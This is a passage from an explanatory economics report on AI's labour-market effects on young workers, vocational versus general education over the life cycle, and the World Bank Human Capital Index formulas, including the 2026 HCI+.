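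The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025. Earlier headline figures were calculated differently, so they are not directly comparable. The 16% in a previous version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) came from a regression that controlled for shocks to individual firms. Those regressions still show a gap in the same direction, but they proved more sensitive than the simple comparison to changes in how the team processed the data.

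In the ADP data, this gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and colleagues of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

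Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated assistance from replacement using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask the AI model Claude to do. People hand over a task in some requests and ask for help doing it in others. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards handing tasks over. Assistance had no clear relationship with employment in this age group, but was associated with employment growth about 2 percentage points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

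This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would affect young workers mainly in occupations where people delegate to Claude. However, the classification is indirect, because it is based on how people use one company's model and Claude does the classifying. An accountant who asks Claude to complete a spreadsheet may be saving an hour rather than replacing a colleague.

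Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and that it complements the tacit knowledge they gain from experience. If so, AI most easily replaces the knowledge that schools and universities are best at teaching. The test of this idea is weak because the team measured codified knowledge partly by how much formal education an occupation requires. This measure's relationship with entry-level employment was no longer significant once they controlled for the share of workers with degrees.

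### Other explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which could have reduced hiring after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of them by comparing employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records back to 2018:

| Characteristics of the occupation held constant | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
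|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education makes by far the largest difference, halving the gap and leaving it only marginally significant. Adding the other two controls makes the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. If having many graduates is simply a sign that an occupation uses knowledge AI can reproduce, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If something else has harmed graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling, 9 points is better. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there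 are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to use as a comparison.

Which interpretation is right matters less for the readiness argument. Whether the cause was AI or something else, entry-level employment fell in the occupations that graduates tend to enter, and a workforce with more graduates would have had more of its young people in those occupations. However, education does not fully explain the decline. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30.

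Critics who blame interest rates point out that American rates started rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but the available measure of sensitivity to rates comes from monetary shocks before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how software companies or consultancies responded in 2022. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a better argument against this explanation.

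Others argue that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this accounts for part of the fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which over-hiring alone would not explain.

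It is also uncertain how well the ADP figures represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, not significantly different from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau's revision of its population weights may explain part of the difference, but the national effect could well be much smaller than 19%.

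Government employment records support the general pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), compared industries within states and found that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in those most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. After ten quarters, employment of this age group in those industries was down by 12%, mainly because of lower hiring. Tucker describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which slightly weakens the case that AI caused it, because few firms had changed how they worked by early 2023. Some, however, may have hired less because they expected to make such changes.

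### Denmark and recent graduates

In Denmark, by contrast, an updated version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs and among intensive users. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between a group that the technology has reached and a group that it has not.

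Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, report that earnings and hours in Denmark stayed the same even though most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and workers saw gains in productivity. Some workers changed occupation or took on new AI-related tasks.

The Danish and American results are less contradictory than they look. Workers' earnings records cover people who had jobs, so they miss the effect on people who weren't hired. Humlum and Vestergaard also studied workplaces, where lower hiring should reduce total hours. However, if every employer in an occupation hires fewer juniors, whether or not it has adopted chatbots, adopters and non-adopters will differ little. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

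Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether unemployment has risen among young graduates, as one might expect if employers have stopped hiring them. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in education. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Using the same months matters because unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work.

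The study found no spike in unemployment among young graduates in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but are not searching for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market. They are less informative about a gradual decline, because exposed occupations were already falling behind in most earlier summers. The unemployment rate also does not distinguish between kinds of work. A graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst but works in a café counts as employed, though she is missing from the analysts in the payroll data.

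Graduates' difficulty finding work also began long before generative AI. A study by Cline and Kaymak, reported by the Indian news site ThePrint, found that the share of unemployed American graduates aged 22 to 27 who find a job each month has been declining since around 2000. An analyst who compared only 2022 with 2026 could attribute all of the recent decline to AI when some of it would have happened anyway.

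Measures of the whole labour market have changed little. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports, from work with the Budget Lab at Yale, that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A small group could still be severely affected. In the ADP data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10% of workers, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point difference in their employment growth amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2%, of all jobs in the sample.

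### Jobs that employers never offered

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that tried to count missing white-collar jobs directly. The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had continued on its path from 2005 to 2019. According to the report, the difference of 1.5 million is mostly due to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

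The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, uses growth from 2015 to 2019 and finds about twice as many missing jobs. His figures also seem to cover a somewhat larger set of jobs, but small differences in assumed growth matter a good deal on their own. In a sector with 30 million jobs in 2019, growth of 1.5% a year would give 33.3 million in 2026, and growth of 1.9% would give 34.2 million. The higher rate therefore adds 900,000 missing jobs, even though the number of people at work is the same.

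The cause of a shortfall is also unclear. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors alongside AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022 even though their contribution to GDP had risen. If weak demand were the main problem, output should have weakened too. But firms that overhired in 2021 could also have produced more with fewer staff, even without AI.

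Entry-level job postings are another hint. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share across the whole economy had hardly changed.

Displacement statistics miss this kind of loss because a firm can shrink without dismissing anybody. Suppose a bank employs 100 analysts. Each year 15 leave for other jobs or retire, and the bank normally hires 15 graduates to replace them. If it hires only five this year because software now does the routine analysis, it ends the year with 90 analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would count nobody as displaced, because the 15 analysts left by choice and the ten graduates the bank would otherwise have hired never worked there.

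The formula p × L therefore gives an expected loss of zero at this bank, however exposed the analysts are. Including new entrants would require adding a second term, q × M, where q is the probability that a job a graduate would have got no longer exists, and M is her loss from taking the next best option. More education might reduce M by giving her more options, but it could also increase q if it prepared her for exposed work.

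Both terms are hard to estimate because nobody knows which ten graduates the bank would have hired. Researchers can survey displaced workers about their previous earnings, but graduates don't know which offers they would have received. Researchers can therefore only compare groups, such as young people entering more and less exposed occupations, or compare employment with an earlier trend.

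## Vocational enrolment and the trade-off between specific and general skills

Many economists take high vocational enrolment as a sign that a workforce is less ready for automation, because they expect people who trained for one occupation to struggle when that occupation changes. But if graduates' jobs are among the most exposed to AI, a country might prepare by training more electricians and fewer analysts, and high vocational enrolment would then seem to indicate readiness.

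### Counting vocational students

A vocational programme prepares people to enter a particular occupation directly, while a general programme does not aim at any particular group of jobs. Statisticians report vocational enrolment in several ways. The World Bank's *Secondary education, vocational pupils* is a head count, so populous countries tend to have high figures. The vocational share is the percentage of secondary students in vocational programmes, though some sources divide only by the number of students in the upper years. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goal indicator is the percentage of all people aged 15 to 24 who are in technical or vocational programmes.

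These measures can give very different figures for the same students. Suppose a country has 100,000 people of each age. All of them spend four years in lower secondary school, where every course is general, and three years in upper secondary school, where half take a vocational programme. The country then has 150,000 vocational students among 700,000 secondary students. They make up 21% of all secondary students but 50% of those in upper secondary school. The UN figure, which divides by the one million people aged 15 to 24, is 15%.

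The UN figure also rises with the length of programmes. If everyone took a two-year vocational course between the ages of 15 and 24, the figure would be 20%, and with a four-year course it would be 40%. The indicator is also meant to cover training outside formal education, but administrative records often omit such training.

It is also not always clear which programmes are vocational. Official American figures from the 1990s classed 8% of secondary qualifications as vocational. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) analysed a survey in which 20% of American men with secondary education described theirs as vocational, and about 60% gave an answer that fitted neither the vocational nor the general category.

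### What the share leaves out

Countries with similar vocational shares can train people very differently. In Belgium, Finland and the Netherlands, most vocational students learn in schools, while Germany, Denmark and Switzerland rely heavily on apprenticeships. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner (2022) report in *IT skills, occupation specificity and job separations* that Swiss apprentices spend three or four days a week at a company and one or two at a vocational school. About two-thirds of young people in Switzerland take this route, and independent examiners test them at the end of their training.

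Enrolment figures do not show whether students finish. A country where half drop out can have the same vocational enrolment share as one where nearly all qualify. The figures also do not show what students are learning. Switzerland offers apprenticeships in about 220 occupations, and the prospects of a future dairy technologist may be largely unrelated to those of a future pharmacy assistant.

Hanushek and colleagues found that men with higher literacy scores or better-educated mothers were more likely to have had a general education, so if vocational graduates do worse later on, their schooling may not be the reason. Germans take pride in the classroom teaching in their vocational programmes, which could even be better than the teaching in some other countries' general programmes.

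A vocational share of 60% might mean that employers train most young people well, or that schools send weak pupils to courses that employers ignore. A low share might mean that a country gives everyone a broad education, or that most teenagers have left school and only an academic elite remains.

### Why specific skills might slow adaptation

Krueger and Kumar (2004), in *Skill-Specific rather than General Education*, model households choosing between general education, which teaches concepts, and vocational education, which teaches particular skills. General education costs more, but it lets people operate new technologies. Firms weigh the cost of adopting a technology against the extra profit, and adopt less when few workers can use it. In the model, an economy whose policies favour vocational education therefore grows more slowly.

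Krueger and Kumar applied this idea to Europe's weak growth since the 1980s in a follow-up, *US-Europe Differences in Technology-Driven Growth*. They argued that Europe's vocational focus might have worked well in the 1960s and 1970s but held growth back once new technologies began to arrive more quickly. They compared education policy with the usual explanations, rigid labour markets and product regulation, and concluded that education policy played a major role. This result comes from a model that leaves out many differences between Europe and the United States.

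Even if Krueger and Kumar are right about growth, slower adoption has a mixed effect on displacement. A country that installs new machines slowly may have a lower p in the formula p × L for some years, because fewer workers lose their jobs each year. L may still be higher if the workers who do lose their jobs find it hard to learn something else. To find out, researchers have to follow people with different kinds of education as they age.

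### Employment over a working life

Hanushek and colleagues used the International Adult Literacy Survey, which tested and interviewed adults in 18 countries between 1994 and 1998. They concentrated on 11 countries with large vocational systems: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Switzerland. They studied men aged 16 to 65 who had finished at least secondary education and were no longer studying. They left out women because women's participation in work had changed greatly between generations.

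Their model is, in simplified form:

employment = normal pattern by age + β₁ × G + β₂ × G × (age − 16) + controls

G is 1 for a man with a general education and 0 for one with a vocational education. β₁ is the difference between their chances of employment at 16, and β₂ is how much that difference changes with each year of age. Hanushek and colleagues put little weight on β₁, because it partly reflects who chooses each kind of education. They focused on β₂, which this selection does not affect as long as it has not changed between generations.

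In the simplest version of the analysis by Hanushek and colleagues, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to be employed at age 16 than men with a vocational education. This gap shrank by 2.1 points every ten years, and by age 49 the men with a general education were more likely to be employed. Hampf and Woessmann (2016), in *Vocational vs. General Education and Employment over the Life-Cycle*, repeated the analysis with data on 29,452 men in 16 countries from the first cycle of the Survey of Adult Skills (2011–12). Ten of these countries had large vocational systems. The table gives the results of both studies, along with one from a large German household survey that Hanushek and colleagues also used. The last column extends each linear trend to age 60.

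| Men in the sample | Gap at 16 (general minus vocational), in points | Change per ten years | General moves ahead at | Gap at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, 1994–98 | −6.9 | +2.1 | 49 | +2.3 |
| 10 countries, 2011–12 | −10.0 | +3.2 | 48 | +4.1 |
| Germany, 2006, without occupations where most workers often stand | −13.6 | +5.1 | 43 | +8.9 |

The disadvantage of vocational education later in working life is fairly small in the two international samples, but larger in countries with many apprenticeships. In the 2011–12 data for Austria, Denmark and Germany, men with a general education overtook those with a vocational education at age 44 on average. Neither study found any pattern in countries without large vocational systems, although students there may also be less sure which type of course they took.

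The ages at which the lines cross are imprecise. Hanushek and colleagues' estimate moved from 49 to 54 when they accounted for literacy scores. The change with age is more stable. It is 2.2 points per decade in Hampf and Woessmann's preferred version, almost exactly what Hanushek and colleagues found for the 1990s.

General education overtakes vocational education much sooner in earnings. In the German household survey, men with a general education began to earn more at about age 30. Hanushek and colleagues also estimated lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries of their sample, discounting future income at 3% a year. Lifetime earnings were 24% higher with a general education in Germany and 6% higher in Denmark, but in Switzerland they were 8% higher with a vocational education. They suggest that general skills pay off more in economies that change quickly, since Swiss output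 per head grew by only 1.1% a year between 1970 and 2000, about half the Danish and German rates. But with only three countries, almost any difference between Switzerland and the other two would fit this pattern. The lifetime totals also depend on β₁, the estimate they trust least.

### Ageing, selection and early retirement

Both surveys interviewed each man once, so comparing a 25-year-old with a 60-year-old means comparing two different men and assuming that the younger will eventually resemble the older. A man who was 60 in 1995 left school around 1950. If only the most able pupils received a general education then, but half of all pupils did by 1985, older men with a general education would do better simply because they were a more select group.

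When Hanushek and colleagues included literacy scores, the change fell from 2.1 to 1.9 points per decade, so selection may explain a little of it. Matching each vocationally educated man to a similar man with a general education produced nearly the same results. If one generation had received unusually poor vocational training, the pattern would have moved up the age range by about 16 years by the newer survey in 2011–12, but it didn't. A steady change in who chooses each type of education could still produce the same slope in both surveys.

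Early retirement is another possible explanation. A bricklayer who stops working at 58 may have outdated skills, a bad back or a generous pension. Hanushek and colleagues checked for physical strain by comparing men within the same occupational group and by dropping occupations that involve heavy lifting or a lot of standing. The German pattern remained. Across the 11 countries, when they counted only men who were working or looking for work, the result was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant at conventional levels. They consider that test too strict because older Germans who lost their jobs often moved from unemployment into early retirement.

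Their study of plant closures in Austria avoids the problem of voluntary retirement and is the closest this research comes to measuring displacement. They matched 3,417 men aged 35 to 55 who lost their jobs in closures between 1982 and 1988 to 21,504 similar men whose plants stayed open, and followed them for up to ten years. Relative to the comparison group, employment fell by about 20% among white-collar workers under 50 and by 26% among older ones. Employment fell less among blue-collar workers than among white-collar workers for those under 50, but more for those over 50.

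Hanushek and colleagues used blue-collar work as a stand-in for vocational education because the Austrian records did not include schooling. The substitute is rough because only about 13% of white-collar workers had a clearly general education, compared with virtually no blue-collar workers. If mixed programmes count as general, the figures are 46% and 5%. The result for older workers also depends on how employment is measured. When the team used the absolute chance of employment instead of employment relative to similar workers, blue-collar and white-collar men over 50 were equally likely to be employed.

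All these comparisons leave out people who never finished secondary school. Some pupils may stay in education only because a practical course interests them. If so, their alternative to a vocational qualification is no qualification rather than a general one, and the comparisons miss one of the main benefits of vocational education.

### Evidence from admission cut-offs and reforms

A better way to separate the effects of schooling from those of selection is to compare people who received different kinds of education almost by chance. Finland's admission system makes this possible. Applicants rank up to five programmes, and popular programmes admit those with the highest scores. Someone who just misses the cut-off for a general school and goes to a vocational one is probably much like someone who just got into the general school.

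Silliman and Virtanen (2019) used these cut-offs to study people for about 15 years after admission. Admission to the vocational track raised annual income at age 31 by 7%, with no sign that the benefit was shrinking. The published version, Silliman and Virtanen (2022), found that the benefit lasted at least until the mid-thirties.

In simple averages for the same country, however, students from the general track overtake vocational students in earnings at 27 or 28, and by 33 the vocational group earns €4,000 a year less, according to a summary on VoxEU. Yet among people close to the cut-offs, vocational education still raises income at 33. This suggests that selection, rather than an early loss in the value of vocational skills, produces much of the early reversal in earnings. It also makes the similar reversal in Germany at about 30 harder to interpret.

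Silliman and Virtanen also found that admission to the vocational track did not make people more likely to work in jobs at risk from automation or offshoring. They published this result before ChatGPT's release, so their measure of risk reflects older technology.

The Finnish results apply to applicants near the cut-offs, and the benefits were larger for those who preferred vocational education. The results might not hold if a government pushed academic pupils into vocational courses to raise the vocational share of enrolment. Most Finnish vocational students learn in schools, whereas Hanushek and colleagues found the largest late-career disadvantage in countries with apprenticeships.

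Silliman and Virtanen calculate that the benefit of vocational education over a whole career is unlikely to become negative, partly because they discount later earnings. At 3% a year, a loss that comes 30 years after a gain must be about 2.4 times as large to cancel it out. Discounting is useful to a 16-year-old choosing a school, but a government that wants to know how displaced 55-year-olds will cope should count the later loss in full.

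A 1973 reform in Romania moved many pupils from vocational training into general education. In *General education versus vocational training*, Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2010) compared people born on either side of the reform's cutoff date. Men who received more general education were less likely to do manual or craft work, but were about as likely to be in the labour force and earned about the same. These men were in their early thirties when communism collapsed, so they should have had an advantage if general skills help people adapt to economic upheaval. The data end in 2002, when the men were about 44.

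Between 1988 and 1993, Sweden piloted vocational programmes that lasted a year longer than usual and had more general content. Hall (2016), in *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?*, found that the students who took them were no less likely to be unemployed during the recession of 2008 to 2010, when they were in their thirties. Those who had started with low marks were more likely to be unemployed, perhaps because more of them had dropped out of the longer programmes.

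Norway's 1994 reform also added general content to vocational programmes, but it expanded access to apprenticeships and gave vocational students a route into higher education as well. Bertrand, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2021), in *Improving Educational Pathways to Social Mobility*, compared students born just before and after the reform's cut-off date of 1 January 1978. They found that the reform improved social mobility, particularly among men, but somewhat widened the earnings gap between men and women. Because these changes happened together, the study cannot isolate the effect of general skills.

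None of these four studies followed people past 50. They cast doubt on the idea that vocational graduates fall behind in their thirties, but vocational men in the international surveys were still more likely to be employed at that age, and their disadvantage appeared later. Some of the people in the four studies are now old enough for researchers to check whether the same happened to them. The Romanian men born in 1958 turned 50 in 2008, and the oldest Swedish students around 2022. The first Norwegians affected by the reform will turn 50 in 2028.

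### How specific is an occupation?

The discussion so far has treated every vocational course as equally specific. A policy brief by EENEE (2021), a European network of education economists, takes a similar view and recommends fewer narrow apprenticeships and more general content. Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger disagree in SGAB's *Wie berufsspezifisch sollte die Berufsbildung sein?* (2021). They argue that an occupation is specific if few other jobs use a similar combination of skills, which need not depend on how many people train for it or how much time they spend in a classroom. For example, many employers want the sales techniques that a shop apprentice learns at work, but few can use the building law that a student learns in school.

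The combination of skills matters because even common skills can be hard to use together. Many jobs need marketing and many need materials science, but few need both. Far more jobs need both marketing and customer service.

Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner measured specificity using the official curricula of 164 Swiss apprenticeships. These contain 22,009 learning goals, such as being able to organise a digital archive so that colleagues can use it. A language-processing program grouped the goals into 248 skills and calculated how much of each curriculum concerned each skill. The researchers could then calculate the distance between any two occupations, which is large if their skills overlap little. The specificity of occupation a is its average distance from all jobs:

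specificity of a = Σ (distance from a to b × b's share of employment)

In a hypothetical economy, 60% of people work in sales, 35% in care and 5% as dental technicians. The distance from dental technology is 0.9 to sales and 0.7 to care, and the distance between sales and care is 0.4. A dental technician's specificity is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.79. A sales assistant's is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.19.

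Specificity can change even if the training stays the same. If automation reduced sales to 30% of employment and care grew to 65%, a sales assistant's specificity would rise to 0.31, because fewer jobs would use her skills. A score based on today's employment may therefore understate the risk to people in large occupations that automation is about to shrink.

By the Swiss measure, pharmacy assistants and hotel staff have especially general skills, while dairy technologists and interior decorators have specific ones. Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2018), in *Occupational specificity*, found that people with more specific training earn more but change occupations less easily. According to Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger, the higher pay lasts only while people can stay in the occupation they trained for. Those who have to leave lose more income and are likely to be unemployed for longer.

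An occupation with specific skills can look like a success until demand for it falls, which matters for measuring readiness. *The value of specific skills in a globalized world* (Eggenberger, Janssen and Backes-Gellner, 2019) studies such changes in demand using the growth of German trade with China and Eastern Europe after 1990. Its sample consists of West Germans who had chosen their occupations before then, when few people could have predicted the fall of the Iron Curtain.

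A €1,000 increase in the measure of import competition cost workers with very specific skills about 12% of a year's pay in total over ten years, compared with about 6% for workers with very general skills. The same increase in exports raised pay by about 18% for workers with very specific skills and about 6% for those with very general skills. On average, workers with specific skills gained more from trade, but their outcomes varied more. Workers under 40 had no losses from imports, which fits the employment surveys, where the disadvantage appears late in workers' careers.

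Automation could help some workers with specific skills and hurt others. Electricians with scarce skills may gain a lot if AI makes building cheaper and people build more, while workers in a narrow occupation may lose a lot if AI replaces its main tasks. A readiness score would have to predict which occupations will gain or lose, and the vocational share of enrolment does not contain that information.

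Workers' higher pay before a shock may not make up for their weaker position after it. Using data from France and the United States, Barany and Holzheu (2025) found that, among people with similar levels of skill, greater specialisation tends to worsen an unemployed person's prospects. This finding concerns people already out of work, so it does not contradict the average gains from trade in Germany.

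### Updating what students learn

Occupational training can stay current if its curriculum changes with the work. Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger argue that updating curricula matters most when technology changes quickly, and that the process should involve firms already using new methods. Swiss curricula are legally binding, so an update applies to every new apprentice in the occupation.

The type of skill a new curriculum adds also matters. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner studied the earnings of Swiss workers who lost their jobs involuntarily between 1999 and 2010. They distinguished generic computer skills, such as online research and spreadsheets, from expert ones, such as programming and computer-aided design. In highly specific occupations, workers whose training included more generic computer skills had smaller earnings losses. Expert skills did not reduce losses in these occupations,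 and older workers who had them lost more, possibly because their skills had become outdated. Neither type made much difference in general occupations.

Adding the latest specialist software to a curriculum could therefore help students get their first job but do little for them if they later lose it. The evidence is correlational, and occupations that require spreadsheets may differ in other ways from those that don't. Only 61 of the 164 curricula contained any generic computer skills, and in those 61 they made up about 3% of the curriculum on average.

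Like school reforms, new curricula reach the workforce slowly. If a country revised every three-year apprenticeship in 2026, the first students trained under the new curricula would qualify in 2029. Seven classes would have graduated by the end of 2035. If each person works for 45 years, those classes would make up about 16% of the workforce. Everyone else would have to learn the new material at work or through retraining.

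Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner had to assume that older workers had kept their skills up to date. They assigned everyone in an occupation the skills in its latest curriculum for the period, even people who had trained decades earlier. If many older workers had fallen behind, the scores would be least accurate for those workers, who most need to adapt.

### AI and the trades

The case for general education assumes that specific skills lose their value faster than general ones. Hanushek and colleagues call this a presumption because they did not measure it directly. The presumption was plausible when automation mostly meant machine tools and software for routine work. Language models, however, are good at drafting and summarising, which schools have traditionally taught as general skills, but they cannot do more specific work such as fitting a boiler in an old house.

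Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than the tacit knowledge people gain from experience. If so, apprentices might also benefit from learning at work, since they spend most of the week with skilled colleagues. But the study examined occupations rather than how people trained for them, so its payroll data do not show whether former apprentices did better than others in the same job.

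Many vocational courses prepare people for office work rather than manual trades. Manning and Aguirre found that American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly able to adapt are concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations, even those where few workers had degrees. A country that expands vocational enrolment through office courses could therefore increase its workers' exposure to AI.

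Estimates of which occupations are safe from automation have also changed in less time than a career lasts. A government that had planned its courses around Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates might have steered pupils towards professional work, which is highly exposed according to later measures. Someone who started an apprenticeship at 16 in 2013 is still under 30, and the estimates might change again before she reaches 50 if robots become able to work reliably on building sites.

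Most apprentices need an employer to take them on, so apprenticeship numbers also depend on firms' hiring. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors, they may offer fewer apprenticeships, and automation would then reduce enrolment. If the young people they turn away take school-based courses in the same subjects instead, the vocational share would stay the same, but fewer students would be learning at work.

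### What an enrolment share can forecast

Analysts can combine vocational enrolment with completion rates and a breakdown by occupation to forecast how many newly qualified electricians or care workers a country will have in a few years, which is useful if employers expect a shortage. In countries with large apprenticeship systems, a high share of students in vocational education is also some evidence that young people without degrees will find work early, though part of their advantage may come from who chooses vocational education.

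The current vocational enrolment share does not show how displaced workers over 50 were trained. Someone who is 55 in 2026 would typically have started an apprenticeship around 1987, so the share from that year would be more relevant. Even that would be a weak guide, since Germany and Switzerland both train many young people through apprenticeships, yet estimates of lifetime advantage favour general education in Germany and vocational education in Switzerland.

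A better forecast of L would start with the occupations that a country's current workers trained for. Suppose half the students in each of two countries are in vocational programmes, but one country trains mainly pharmacy assistants and the other mainly dairy technologists. The Swiss research suggests that the dairy technologists would lose more if they had to leave their occupation. Forecasting how many of them will have to leave also requires knowing which tasks dairies are likely to automate, and how soon.

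## The World Bank Human Capital Index and its 2026 successor

The World Bank's Human Capital Index (HCI) makes it easier to compare countries by combining education and health in a single score, while enrolment and attainment describe only education.

The World Bank launched the index in October 2018, together with its *World Development Report 2019* on how technology is changing work. The report discussed fears that robots would take people's jobs and called investment in human capital a priority for governments. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, said that nobody knows which jobs today's primary-school pupils will compete for. He wanted schools to teach skills such as problem-solving and empathy, which should be useful whatever those jobs are, and hoped the index would push governments to prepare people for the future economy (World Bank (2018)). The index was therefore linked to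 automation from the start, although its formula includes no measure of technology.

The HCI's main purpose was political. Spending on young children brings no economic return until they start work, so governments are tempted to build roads instead. The World Bank's *The Human Capital Project* (2018) gives the example of Germany, where poor results in the OECD's first PISA tests led to school reforms. The Bank hoped the HCI would prompt similar action elsewhere. The first edition of the index covered 157 countries, and a 2020 update covered 174. By October 2026, more than 100 governments had joined the World Bank's Human Capital Project, the wider programme that includes the index.

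### How the 2018 index works

The HCI estimates how productive a child born today will be as a worker, compared with how productive she would be with full health and a complete education. Aart Kraay, a World Bank economist, set out the method. IHSN's *Step 20*, part of a guide to a population simulation by the International Household Survey Network, gives the formula in a form equivalent to this:

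HCI = C × exp(0.08 × (S − 14)) × exp((0.65 × (A − 1) + 0.35 × (N − 1)) / 2)

- C is the share of children who survive to age five.
- S is learning-adjusted years of schooling, up to a maximum of 14.
- A is the share of 15-year-olds who will live to 60.
- N is the share of children under five who are not stunted, meaning far too short for their age, usually because of poor nutrition or repeated infections.

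The function exp compounds percentage changes, as interest compounds in a bank account. With a weight of 0.08, each learning-adjusted year raises productivity by about 8%.

The health weights come from research on height, because people who were healthier as children tend to be taller and to earn more. Each centimetre of height is worth about 3.4% of earnings. Kraay equates the difference between the worst and best possible adult survival with 19.2 cm, and the difference between universal stunting and none with 10.2 cm. Multiplying these by 3.4% gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Both indicators reflect the same underlying health, so the formula averages them to avoid counting it twice.

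Take the earlier example of a country with 7.7 learning-adjusted years of schooling. Suppose also that 95% of children survive to age five, 80% of 15-year-olds will reach 60 and 70% of young children are not stunted:

- Schooling: exp(0.08 × (7.7 − 14)) = 0.60
- Health: exp((0.65 × (−0.20) + 0.35 × (−0.30)) / 2) = 0.89
- HCI: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.51

A child born there can expect to be about half as productive as she would be with full health and complete education. The World Bank concludes that output per worker in such a country could roughly double in the long run if it achieved both.

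In the 2018 results that Liu discusses, Singapore scored 0.868 and Chad 0.293. Chad's 2.6 learning-adjusted years of schooling give it a schooling term of 0.40, so survival and health must together contribute a factor of about 0.73. On the formula's logarithmic scale, schooling accounts for about three-quarters of Chad's shortfall.

A score near zero is practically impossible. A country with no schools would have a schooling term of 0.33, and the health term cannot fall below 0.61. With both terms at those values and every child surviving to age five, the index would be about 0.20.

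The formula also leaves out employment. Two countries with equally healthy and well-schooled children receive the same score even if half the adults in one have no work. The 2020 update therefore added a utilisation-adjusted HCI. Its simpler version multiplies the HCI by the share of working-age people who have a job, so a country with an HCI of 0.50 and 60% employment scores 0.30. A second version also accounts for whether people's jobs are likely to use their skills. The World Bank also began to publish complementary indicators for adults, such as labour-force participation and youth unemployment, but did not include them in the main score.

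### The Human Capital Index Plus

The Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+), which the World Bank (2026) released in February, extends the calculation from age 18 to age 65. It is the sum of scores for health, education and employment, and its maximum is 325. A one-point difference corresponds to about 1% of expected lifetime earnings.

The formulas below follow the World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* because the scoring table in the Bank's summary of the findings, *The Human Capital Index+ 2026* (2026), contains errors. For example, the row for adults who work without a wage repeats the formula for young people.

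The health score keeps the 2018 weights for adult survival and stunting but drops survival to age five:

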